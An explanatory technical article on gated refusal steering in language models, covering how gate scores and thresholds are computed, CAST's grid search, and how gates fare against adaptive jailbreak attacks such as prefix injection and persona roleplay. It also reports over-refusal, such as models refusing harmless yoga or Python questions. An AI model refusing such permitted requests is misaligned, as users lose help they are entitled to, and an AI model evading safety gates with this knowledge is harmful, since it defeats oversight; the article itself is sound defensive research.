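# Setting the Detection Threshold for Conditional Refusal Steering When Attackers Adapt

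## Refusal steering, its gate and the two errors a gate can make

Conditional refusal steering is a way of making a large language model decline harmful requests by altering its internal computation while it runs, without changing its trained weights. A small test, called the gate, computes a number for each prompt. If that number is above a fixed threshold, the system pushes the model towards refusing; otherwise the model answers as it normally would. A threshold that is too high lets harmful requests through, while one that is too low makes the model refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

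### Activations and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the lists it receives and adds that result to them. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation, or "hidden state" in many papers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. At the end of each run through the layers, called a forward pass, the model converts the final activation into a prediction of the next token, appends that token to the text and starts another run.

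A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in that space. If so, moving an activation along a direction should change what the model writes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tried this with a method they named activation addition. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other, and kept the difference as a steering vector. They then added a scaled copy of the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processed some unrelated prompt:

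h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v the steering vector and α the scaling factor. When steered with a vector for weddings, the older model GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings whatever the prompt. At the best layer, more than 90% of its completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. A small α may have no effect, and a large one can make the text incoherent.

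### Why refusal needs a condition

Refusal can be steered in the same way. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average activations on harmful ones. The result is a refusal vector, a direction that makes the model refuse when added to its activations.

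Adding the refusal vector can make a model refuse any prompt, even a harmless one. Arditi and colleagues added it while models answered 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, and the models began refusing them. Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The formula above doesn't depend on what the user asked, so a shift large enough to make the model refuse a harmful request is often large enough to make it refuse a harmless one.

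A better-aimed vector may not improve the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 refusal directions from prompts of several kinds, including ones about crime and hate speech, impossible requests and incomplete questions. Many of the directions pointed well away from one another. Yet the researchers compare steering to a single control knob, because turning up the strength raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, with much the same trade-off whichever direction they used.

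In *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary refusal vector cut Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full compliance with benign prompts on sensitive subjects from 56.3% to 38.4%. Much of the drop on benign prompts came from cautious partial answers replacing full ones, though outright refusals also rose, from about 5% to about 12%. The paper then optimised a new vector meant to leave benign prompts unaffected. With this vector, full compliance on benign prompts rose to 61.3%, but compliance with harmful requests also rose, to 27.5%, so most of the safety gain was lost.

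Steering may do harm beyond causing refusals. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports amplifying refusal-related features that a separate tool had identified in the model's activations. The model became more robust to attack but did worse on several benchmarks, including on safe inputs with no apparent link to refusal. These harms favor leaving the activations alone unless there is a reason to change them.

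### Three prompts at the gate

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, supplied the missing condition. Write s(x) for the gate score of a prompt x, with higher scores for more harmful-looking prompts, and θ for the threshold. The rule is then:

h′ = h + αv if s(x) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Their method computes the score by comparing the prompt's activations with a second direction, the condition vector. The gate checks the prompt once, on the first forward pass. If it fires, the system adds the refusal vector on every later pass. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) also decide once per prompt in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt tend to score as harmful too. A gate that rechecked at every token would keep firing and push the whole reply towards refusal.

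Suppose θ is 0.65. The scores in this example are invented. A request for a story that romanticises suicide scores 0.91, so the gate fires and the model declines. A request to name two countries that use the euro scores 0.11, so the system does not add the refusal vector and the model answers. Lee and colleagues ran both prompts on a small Qwen model. With the refusal vector always on, the model refused both. With the gate, it refused only the story and answered the question, though it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

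The third prompt, "How do I kill a Python process?", scores 0.53 because its wording resembles that of a violent request, although its meaning does not. It is a benign sensitive query, a legitimate prompt whose subject or wording looks like that of a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ from them by as few words as possible, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". The score is 0.12 below the threshold of θ = 0.65, so the programmer gets an answer.

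Across the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested, always-on steering made the models refuse 46% to 99% of 500 harmless Alpaca prompts. With the gate, they refused 2% to 7%. The gate also reduced refusals of harmful prompts in Hermes 2 Pro, an open model, which refused 19% of 450 such prompts without steering, 98% with always-on steering and 83% with the gate. These whole-system refusal rates do not directly measure how often the gate fired, because a model refuses some prompts unaided and the vector sometimes fails to produce a refusal. The harmless prompts were mostly like the euro example, which is the easy case.

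### Two errors and one threshold

A gate makes an error when it fails to fire on a harmful prompt (a miss) or fires on a benign one (a false alarm). The hit rate is the share of harmful prompts on which the gate fires, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign prompts on which it fires. Papers usually call these the true-positive rate (or recall) and the false-positive rate.

The table lists 20 invented scores, ten for harmful prompts and ten for benign ones, with the outcome at two thresholds. "Passes" means the gate correctly stays off.

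| Gate score | Prompt | θ = 0.65 | θ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | harmful | hit | hit |
| 0.91 | harmful (suicide story) | hit | hit |
| 0.88 | harmful | hit | hit |
| 0.83 | harmful | hit | hit |
| 0.79 | harmful | hit | hit |
| 0.74 | harmful | hit | hit |
| 0.71 | benign sensitive | false alarm | false alarm |
| 0.66 | harmful | hit | hit |
| 0.62 | benign sensitive | passes | **false alarm** |
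| 0.58 | harmful | miss | **hit** |
| 0.53 | benign sensitive (Python process) | passes | **false alarm** |
| 0.47 | harmful | miss | **hit** |
| 0.41 | benign sensitive | passes | passes |
| 0.35 | harmful | miss | miss |
| 0.33 | benign | passes | passes |
| 0.27 | benign | passes | passes |
| 0.22 | benign | passes | passes |
| 0.16 | benign | passes | passes |
| 0.11 | benign (euro countries) | passes | passes |
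| 0.05 | benign | passes | passes |

At θ = 0.65, the gate fires on seven of the ten harmful prompts and one of the ten benign ones. Its operating point is therefore a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Lowering θ to 0.45 makes the gate fire on two more harmful prompts and two more benign ones, including the Python question, so the operating point becomes 90% and 30%. Misses fall and false alarms rise because the scores of harmful and benign prompts overlap.

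*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers models towards constructive alternatives to flat refusal, using a gate that fires when its score is above zero. At lower thresholds on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the gate caught most of what it should have but also fired on far too many other inputs, and overall accuracy fell.

A false alarm matters to the user mainly because it tends to cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses a prompt it should have answered. A false alarm is an error by the gate, but over-refusal occurs in the reply and can happen in a model that has no gate. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of their 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. They also note that a model that refused everything would be perfectly harmless but completely useless. In the table, that model corresponds to θ = 0, where the hit rate and the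 false-alarm rate are both 100%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as θ varies over all its values. When θ is above 0.96, the gate never fires, so both rates are zero. As θ falls, each harmful score it passes adds ten percentage points to the hit rate, and each benign score adds ten to the false-alarm rate. The six highest scores all belong to harmful prompts, so the curve climbs straight to a 60% hit rate with no false alarms. It then rises in steps, reaching a 100% hit rate at a 40% false-alarm rate. An uninformative score would give a diagonal line on average.

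The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a paper on diagnostic imaging, showed that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a gate, it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The table allows 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, and the harmful prompt has the higher score in 90 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. Perfect separation would give 1.0 and guessing 0.5. The AUROC measures how well the scores rank prompts and does not depend on θ, so it is the same at θ = 0.65 and θ = 0.45, and the threshold has to be chosen separately.

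### Prompts chosen against the gate

Developers choose θ using a calibration set, a collection of prompts whose scores they can inspect. The hit rate they measure on harmful prompts holds for future harmful prompts only to the extent that those resemble the measured ones. Jailbreaks may not resemble them. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses "jailbreak" to mean an attempt to make a safety-trained model produce content it would otherwise refuse. A static evaluation tests a gate on jailbreaks and other prompts chosen without reference to that gate, often from a published list. An adaptive attacker chooses prompts using knowledge of the gate or feedback from it. Bosco and Srinivasan assume an adaptive attacker who controls the prompt and may tune it against the detector but cannot alter the detector or the model. Attacks are usually measured by their attack success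 rate, the share of attacked harmful requests that end in a harmful answer as judged by some stated method. This rate can be much higher under adaptive attack than in a static evaluation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, most of them at success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

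The table's 70% hit rate at θ = 0.65 was measured on ten harmful prompts that were not written to score below 0.65. Benign users have no reason to aim for a particular score, but attackers do. A threshold chosen on fixed prompts may not keep the same hit rate when attackers choose prompts to evade it.

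## How the gate scores a prompt and how its threshold is searched for

In conditional activation steering (CAST), the gate score measures how closely a prompt's activation lines up with the condition vector. Lee and colleagues compute that vector from two contrasting sets of prompts, then search for the layer and threshold that best separate the same two sets.

### Building the condition vector

Lee and colleagues built the harmful set from Sorry-Bench, a published collection of unsafe requests in 45 categories. They showed each request to an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, together with two requests from other categories, and had it write new questions that fit the first request's category and kept a similar sentence form. This produced 90 prompts per category, or 4,050 in total. They paired each prompt with a random instruction from Alpaca. One pair matches a harmful request for a misogynistic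 insult with a harmless question about which continent Tunisia is in.

The researchers then run every prompt through the model and, at each layer, average the activations of all the prompt's tokens, so that each prompt becomes a single point. They note that averaging may introduce a length-related bias for long prompts, where the last token's activation may be more informative.

Next the researchers subtract the mean of the harmful and harmless points from every point. This mean-centring removes any offset common to all prompts. Finally they apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most. This direction, the first principal component, is the condition vector for that layer. They repeat the process at each layer.

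Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation in the data without using the labels. That direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones only if the difference between the two sets is the largest source of variation.

### From an activation to a score

To score a new prompt, the gate takes the prompt's average activation h at the chosen layer and projects it onto the condition vector c. The projection is the part of h that lies along c:

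proj(h) = ((h · c) / (c · c)) c

The gate then computes the cosine similarity between h and its projection. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths:

sim(h, g) = (h · g) / (|h| |g|)

Putting the first formula into the second gives a simpler expression:

sim(h, proj(h)) = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

This is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c. Suppose c is (1, 0). An activation of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a similarity of 0.6. An activation of (−3, 4) has a projection that points the opposite way, but its similarity is also 0.6. The formula measures how closely an activation aligns with the axis through c, regardless of its direction along that axis.

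In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to each number in the projection before the comparison, which they say makes the behavior more predictable. Tanh hardly changes numbers close to zero and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1, so a few very large numbers have less influence on the result.

A similarity that looks small can still be well above chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a similarity of 0.05 is about three times that.

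The gate then applies a step function to the similarity once per prompt, which gives 1 if the similarity is above θ and 0 otherwise. In all the published harmfulness gates, the score comes from an earlier layer than those where the refusal vector is added. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the score comes from layer 7, and the refusal vector is added at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24.

### Gates that fire on low similarities

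In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate fires when the similarity is below 0.048. Lee and colleagues explain that different layers may represent the same condition in different directions, so the comparison may have to be "less than" at some layers and "greater than" at others.

Judging from the formulas, this can happen because the condition vector c is computed from centred activations, but the gate compares it with uncentred ones. Suppose that prompts in some model have an average similarity of 0.05 with c, and that harmful and harmless prompts differ from this average by 0.01 in opposite directions. Harmful prompts could then score 0.06 and harmless ones 0.04, or the reverse. The gate can separate the prompts equally well in both cases, but in the second it must fire on low values.

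For Hermes 2 Pro, the gate score is the similarity multiplied by −1, so a higher score still means a more harmful-looking prompt, and hit rates, false-alarm rates and ROC curves can be computed as usual. The threshold θ is −0.048. A prompt with a similarity of 0.040 scores −0.040, which is above θ, so the gate fires.

Reversing the comparison makes the gate fire on exactly the prompts it previously let through. Lee and colleagues used this to restrict a model to one subject. They used a condition vector for health questions and reversed the comparison, so the system adds the refusal vector whenever a prompt does not look like a health question.

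### The grid search

The layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison all have to come from somewhere, and Lee and colleagues find them by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best. Their program runs every training prompt through the model once and stores its similarity at every layer. It then goes through the combinations of layer, threshold and direction, and works out which prompts each would flag. The winner is the combination with the highest F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's errors:

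F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 is 1 when the gate makes no errors and 0 when it catches no harmful prompts. On the 20 invented scores in the earlier table, a threshold of θ = 0.65 gives seven hits, one false alarm and three misses, so F1 is 14/18, or 0.78. At θ = 0.45 it is 18/22, or 0.82. The maximum is 20/24, or 0.83, at θ = 0.34, where the gate catches all ten harmful prompts but also fires on four of the ten benign ones. A search that maximises F1 would choose θ = 0.34 even if the developer would not accept a 40% false-alarm rate.

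Lee and colleagues limited the search to the first half of each model's layers, although the published gate for one model, Danube 3, is at layer 15 of 24. The program can also combine several layers, so that the gate fires if any of them meets the condition. The program replaces its best setting only when a new one has a strictly higher F1, so if a range of thresholds does equally well, it keeps the first one it tried, which may be at the edge of the range. The researchers say that most of their experiments can be repeated within an hour and that the search takes most of that time.

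The search uses the same 8,100 training prompts that produced the condition vector. For testing, Lee and colleagues used 450 Sorry-Bench prompts and 500 Alpaca instructions that were not in the training data. The harmful test prompts are still closely related to the training prompts, because Mixtral wrote the training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench requests. Good results on this test, such as the refusal rates already described, show that the gate works on new prompts from the same two sources, but they are weaker evidence about prompts from other sources.

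The researchers showed that moving θ changes how many prompts the gate flags. When the gate fires on similarities below θ, raising θ makes it flag more. They noted that this could allow finer control but did not explore it, and they used the thresholds with the highest F1 throughout. They published one harmfulness setting per model and no ROC curve, so a developer who wanted fewer false alarms could not tell from the paper how many more harmful prompts would get through.

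### Thresholds belong to one model and one vector

The table gives the settings that Lee and colleagues published for the general harmfulness condition.

| Model | Layer the gate reads | Gate fires when similarity is |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 8 | above 0.031 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 7 | above 0.139 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 8 | below 0.065 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 7 | below 0.048 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 8 | below 0.04 |
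| Zephyr Beta 7B | 2 | above 0.558 |
| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 15 | above 0.05 |

Zephyr's threshold is more than ten times that of Hermes 2 Pro. The useful thresholds were between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr's harmfulness condition and between 0.0 and 0.1 across all the conditions tested on Hermes 2 Pro. If a developer copied either model's rule to the other, the gate would probably never fire.

Closely related models need different settings too. NeuralDaredevil and Hermes 2 Pro both descend from Llama 3 8B, but their gates read different layers and have different thresholds. The two Qwen models have the same design but different sizes, and the larger one's threshold is more than four times the smaller one's. A developer who fine-tunes a model or moves to a larger version will therefore probably have to repeat the search.

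The setting also depends on the condition within one model. At layer 7 of Hermes 2 Pro, the general harmfulness gate fires when the similarity is below 0.048, while the hate speech and sexual content gates fire when it is above 0.029 and 0.037, respectively. Lee and colleagues found that similarities vary more with the model than with the condition. They concluded that no single search range suits every case, and their software lets users look at past similarities to choose a sensible range.

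### Combining several conditions

CAST lets a developer choose which subjects a model refuses by combining conditions with an OR rule. The system adds the refusal vector if any condition is met. Each condition has its own vector, threshold and layer, so a rule such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion" uses two separate checks.

Under an OR rule, each added condition can only increase the number of flagged prompts, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If three conditions each wrongly flag 2% of benign prompts, the combined false-alarm rate is between 2% and 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, and about 5.9% if the mistakes are independent. A search that tunes each threshold separately does not control this combined rate.

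For these narrower conditions, Lee and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,300 Alpaca instructions to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version and "Write three actions for a heist" in the crime version. To build the legal vector, they compared 700 legal prompts, each repeated five times, with 3,500 prompts from the other groups, including the original instructions. Because the rewritten prompts keep much the same sentence structure, the gate has to rely more on their subject.

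### What ordinary instructions leave untested

The general harmfulness gate had harmless examples that were easier to distinguish from the harmful ones. All were random Alpaca instructions, such as a request for three reasons why robots matter in manufacturing. They differ from the harmful prompts in subject, tone and origin as well as intent. A vector that mainly represented insulting language or violent subjects could therefore separate the two sets about as well as one that represented harmful intent.

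Suppose a developer calibrates without the four benign sensitive queries in the table of invented scores. The other six benign prompts score at most 0.33 and the lowest harmful score is 0.35, so a threshold of 0.34 separates the calibration set perfectly, with an F1 of 1. But the four omitted queries score 0.41, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.71, so in use the gate would fire on all of them.

In this example, putting the four prompts back would not change the threshold, because 0.34 also gives the highest F1 on all 20 scores. But the F1 would drop from 1 to 0.83, and the developer would see the false alarms before any user encountered them. With other scores, the threshold could also change.

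Adding more Alpaca instructions would not solve this. Lee and colleagues found that the method's performance levels off fairly quickly as the training data grows, and they suggest that how well the examples represent the concept matters more than how many there are. The rewritten prompts for narrower conditions only partly fill the gap. They include harmless legal and health questions, but the crime gate, for instance, still had no set of harmless questions about crime among its negatives. A question about how police investigate burglaries has the same subject as the crime prompts but a harmless purpose, and the search results don't show which side of θ it would fall on.

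### Using a trained probe instead

A linear probe is a common alternative way to compute a gate score. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s(x) = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training adjusts both so that harmful prompts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. In logistic regression, the usual method, the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into an estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. A score of zero means a probability of 50%.

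Unlike principal component analysis, a probe uses the labels to find its direction. Suppose activations vary along two axes, prompt length and harmfulness. Harmful prompts sit close to +1 on the harmfulness axis and harmless ones close to −1, so the variance along it is a little over 1. If the variance along the length axis is 9, the first principal component will lie along the length axis and be almost useless for detecting harm. A probe trained on the same points will put nearly all its weight on the harmfulness axis. The grid search partly protects CAST from this problem, since a layer with such a vector would have a poor F1 and the search would select another layer.

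The probe also keeps the sign that CAST's similarity discards. Training determines which end of the axis counts as harmful, so the comparison direction doesn't have to be searched for, and the constant b absorbs any offset shared by all prompts. Zero is therefore a natural starting point for θ. It may not be a good final choice, because the estimated probabilities depend on the mix of training prompts, and a score of zero may correspond to a quite different probability of harm on real traffic.

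Using the labels also makes overfitting easier. A probe on 4,096-dimensional activations has 4,097 adjustable parameters, enough that it could probably separate 8,100 prompts perfectly even if their labels were random. A perfect training score therefore proves very little. CAST's search is much less flexible, because the labels affect only the choice of layer, threshold and direction. Developers who use a probe need to limit the size of its weights and set θ on prompts it wasn't trained on. Even then, a probe trained only on Mixtral's harmful prompts and Alpaca's harmless ones could learn to tell the two sources apart, and its threshold would be just as untested on benign sensitive queries.

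### How current toolkits set the threshold

The older of IBM's two libraries that include CAST accompanied the original paper and contains the grid search. Lee, in *activation_steering*, lists two changes made to it in 2025. A July update fixed an error in the centring step, and an August update introduced a new default method for extracting vectors, which gives results closer to the published ones. Both changes can alter the condition vector and therefore every similarity computed from it, so a threshold found with an earlier version needs to be rechecked.

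In the newer library, the user supplies the threshold. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) divides a steering method into parts, including a selector, which chooses the layer and threshold, and a gate, which determines whether to steer. The paper describes finding the best parameters as conceptually and computationally challenging, and lists tools for selecting them as a planned feature. The library trains probes for another steering method, but it uses them to choose where in the model to steer, and that method steers on every prompt.

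IBM's *CAST*, the reference page for the new implementation, gives the library's default threshold as 0.5. The default comparison setting, "larger", means that the threshold is larger than the similarity, so the gate fires when the similarity is below 0.5. The page describes higher thresholds as requiring a stronger match, but under this setting a higher threshold makes the gate fire on more prompts. By default, the gate compares the average activation of the whole input, including any system prompt, so changing the system prompt can also shift the scores.

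*CAST*, a worked example by Lee, Padhi and colleagues for the newer library, makes Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions. It uses settings from the older library's search, under which the gate fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below a threshold of 0.038. Four ordinary requests, such as one for a short story about a dog, have similarities between 0.039 and 0.042, so the gate stays off. Four legal requests have similarities between 0.030 and 0.035, so it fires. With the default threshold of 0.5, it would have fired on all eight.

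The margins in this example are narrow, with the dog story only about 0.0014 above the threshold. The F1 from the search was 0.829 for this setting, so the gate made a fair number of mistakes on the tuning prompts, even though it made none on these eight. If misses and false alarms were equally numerous, it missed about one legal prompt in six. The original paper gives a different setting for the same model and condition, with the gate at layer 4 and firing below 0.021.

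The newer library can also run a steering method over a list of parameter values and compare the results. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate this by varying the steering strength of another method. A developer could do the same with θ, but would still have to supply the test prompts, including the benign sensitive ones that the original search left out.

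## From a firing gate to a refusal

The refusal rate depends on the model and the refusal vector as well as the gate, so a developer who tunes θ by counting refusals needs a way to separate their effects.

### The composition formula

Let q be the share of prompts on which the gate fires, r₁ the share that the model refuses under steering, and r₀ the share that it refuses without steering. The refusal rate of the whole system is then:

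refusal rate = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀

The gate's firing rate q is the hit rate on harmful prompts and the false-alarm rate on benign ones. Suppose the gate fires on 80 of 100 harmful prompts, steering produces a refusal 90% of the time, and the model refuses 20% of harmful prompts without steering. The system then refuses 72 of the 80 steered prompts and 4 of the other 20, for a refusal rate of 76%.

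Solving for q gives a way to estimate how often a gate fired when a paper reports only refusals:

q = (refusal rate − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

The value of r₀ comes from a run without steering, and r₁ from a run with steering always on. Both are measured on all the prompts, but the formula requires r₁ for only the prompts on which the gate fires and r₀ for only the rest. The estimate therefore assumes that steering works equally well on both groups of prompts, and that the model is equally likely to refuse either group without steering.

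### What CAST's refusal rates imply about its gates

Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.33% of harmful prompts. It refused 98.00% with always-on steering and 83.33% with the gate, which implies a hit rate of (83.33 − 19.33) / (98.00 − 19.33), or about 81%. On harmless prompts, the corresponding refusal rates were 1.0%, 91.8% and 2.4%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

The hit rate depends moderately on the assumption. If the model refused none of the missed prompts unaided, the hit rate would be 85%. If the gate missed every prompt the model refused unaided, which is implausible, the hit rate would be 65%. The false-alarm rate is estimated from very few refusals, since the gated model refused 12 of the 500 harmless prompts and the unsteered model refused 5.

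The table shows the same calculation for all seven models that Lee and colleagues tested. Each group of three figures gives the refusal rate without steering, with always-on steering and with the gate.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Implied hit rate | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 / 100.0 / 90.7 | 83% | 0.0 / 96.4 / 2.2 | 2.3% |
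| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 159% (impossible) | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 | 0.3% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 78% | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 | 0.6% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 81% | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 | 1.5% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 82% | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 | 0.9% |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 83% | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 | 7.0% |
| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 76% | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 | 2.6% |

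Excluding the larger Qwen model, the gated systems refused between 70% and 91% of harmful prompts, but their implied hit rates varied less, from 76% to 83%. Danube's low refusal rate comes mostly from its refusal vector. Even a gate that fired on every harmful prompt would have raised that rate only to 77%.

The difference r₁ − r₀ also determines how much a developer gains by lowering the threshold. Raising the hit rate by ten percentage points would raise the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 7.9 points on Hermes 2 Pro, 3.1 on Danube and 0.4 on the larger Qwen model, which already refuses most harmful prompts without steering. A developer can therefore have good reason to set different thresholds for two gates with identical ROC curves.

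The impossible figure for the larger Qwen model shows that the assumption can fail. Under the formula, the gated refusal rate has to lie between the unsteered and always-steered rates, but the gated model refused 390 of the 450 harmful prompts and the always-steered model refused only 380. Steering probably turned some refusals into other replies, and the gate didn't fire on some of those prompts. The result for this model is also sensitive to small changes in the counts because the formula divides by a difference of only 17 prompts.

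The counting method also adds some error. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained a phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "consequences", so a helpful answer about the consequences of a war would count as a refusal.

On newer models, a false alarm almost always becomes a refusal, at least for ordinary requests. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B toward refusal on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, and the models answered only 0 to 3 of them.

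Cheng and colleagues also traced how the vector produces this effect. Attention in each layer determines which earlier tokens the model draws on and what information it copies from them. Holding the choice of tokens at its unsteered values removed only about 9% of steering's effect on average, while holding the copied information fixed removed 64%. Part of what the vector adds to the copied information points in the same direction regardless of the prompt. This somewhat supports the assumption that steering works about equally well on fired and unfired prompts, although later layers still combine the addition with the prompt's content.

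### Always-on and gated steering under attack

Bosco and Srinivasan measured both how often their gate fired and what the model replied. Their main experiments used Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention that carries information forward in a running state. The gate is a linear probe that fires when its estimated probability of harm is above 0.5. They tested 200 harmful prompts in each of three published jailbreak families, and measured over-refusal on 100 benign sensitive queries.

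| System | Attack success: prefix injection | Attack success: persona roleplay | Attack success: fictional framing | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Always-on steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Gated steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Gated, CAST-style refusal vector | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

Gated and always-on steering had the same attack success because the gate fired on every attacked prompt, so both systems steered all of them. Over-refusal stayed at the unsteered rate because the gate fired on none of the benign queries. Those queries were an easy test because the researchers had trained the probe on benign prompts of the same kind. On a harder benign collection, the gate fired on 21% of the prompts.

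The composition formula also applies to attack success. If a₁ is the attack success rate with steering and a₀ the rate without it, the system's rate is q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀. Because q is already 100% for the roleplay attacks, a lower threshold cannot reduce their 30% success rate. The steered model opened 169 of its 200 replies to these attacks with a refusal, but in at least 28 of those 169 it went on to comply.

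Steering can make an attack more successful. On Mistral-7B, with the gate firing on all the harmful prompts, roleplay attack success rose from 63.5% to 78.0%. Here a₁ is higher than a₀, so each additional hit raises the measured attack success rate. A developer who saw only the final rate might raise the threshold, even though the steering caused the problem.

### Steering strength as a second setting

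Both r₁ and a₁ depend on the steering strength α, which a developer must choose along with θ. Lee and colleagues searched for the threshold automatically but set the strength by hand, using values from 1.1 for Zephyr to 26 for Danube. These strengths are not comparable across models, because Danube had the highest α and the weakest response. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning.

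Bosco and Srinivasan varied α on Mistral-7B under prefix injection, again with the gate firing on every harmful prompt. They counted a reply as coherent if it passed a simple check for repetition.

| α | Attack success | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 15% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 78% | 89% |
| 4.0 | 87% | 40% |

Only a narrow range of steering strengths reduced attack success far below the unsteered rate of 97%. At α = 3, attack success rose back to 78%, but only 11% of the replies failed the coherence check, so incoherent text cannot explain most of the rise. Llama-3.1-8B was much less sensitive to steering strength. Attack success against it was 26% without steering and 7% or less at every strength from 0.5 to 4.

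Other kinds of steering behave similarly. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of personality traits peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then declined, while coherence fell steadily as strength increased.

The best strength also depends on the length of the reply. Bosco and Srinivasan chose α = 4 for Falcon-Mamba using 64-token replies. When they allowed 256 tokens, attack success under prefix injection rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and only 10.5% of the replies were coherent. Strengths of 1 and 2 kept the text coherent but did not reduce attack success, and no strength they tried achieved both. A user who triggered a false alarm at α = 4 could get incoherent text instead of a polite refusal.

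### When broken text counts as a successful attack

The 100% attack success in the last row of the Falcon-Mamba table is misleading because the judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier, scored incoherent replies as unsafe. In this version, Bosco and Srinivasan computed the refusal vector from the running total that the layers add to, as CAST does, instead of from each layer's separate contribution. At the strength they used, the vector turned the model's replies into repetitive text, and only 9.5% of the replies to harmful prompts were coherent. This version still used their own probe as its gate, so it doesn't test CAST's condition vector or threshold.

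The result also depended on steering strength. At α = 2, half the value in the main comparison, the CAST-style version had an attack success rate of 41%, which is far below 100% but still far above the 5% for the paper's own gate under the same attack.

Scoring broken text as unsafe would make a threshold sweep misleading. Under roleplay, attack success was 81.5% when the CAST-style version did not steer and 100% when it steered every prompt. Lowering θ to catch more attacks would therefore raise the measured success rate from 81.5% towards 100%. Minimizing that rate would mean setting θ so high that the gate never fired, even though the probe was detecting every attack.

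The opposite scoring rule, used in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), counts a reply as harmful only if it is also coherent, so a low harmful rate may mean only that the model has stopped producing readable text. In that paper, when Qwen3.5-27B was steered with a vector unrelated to refusal, all 313 replies were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. In that case, a threshold sweep would favor firing on every input.

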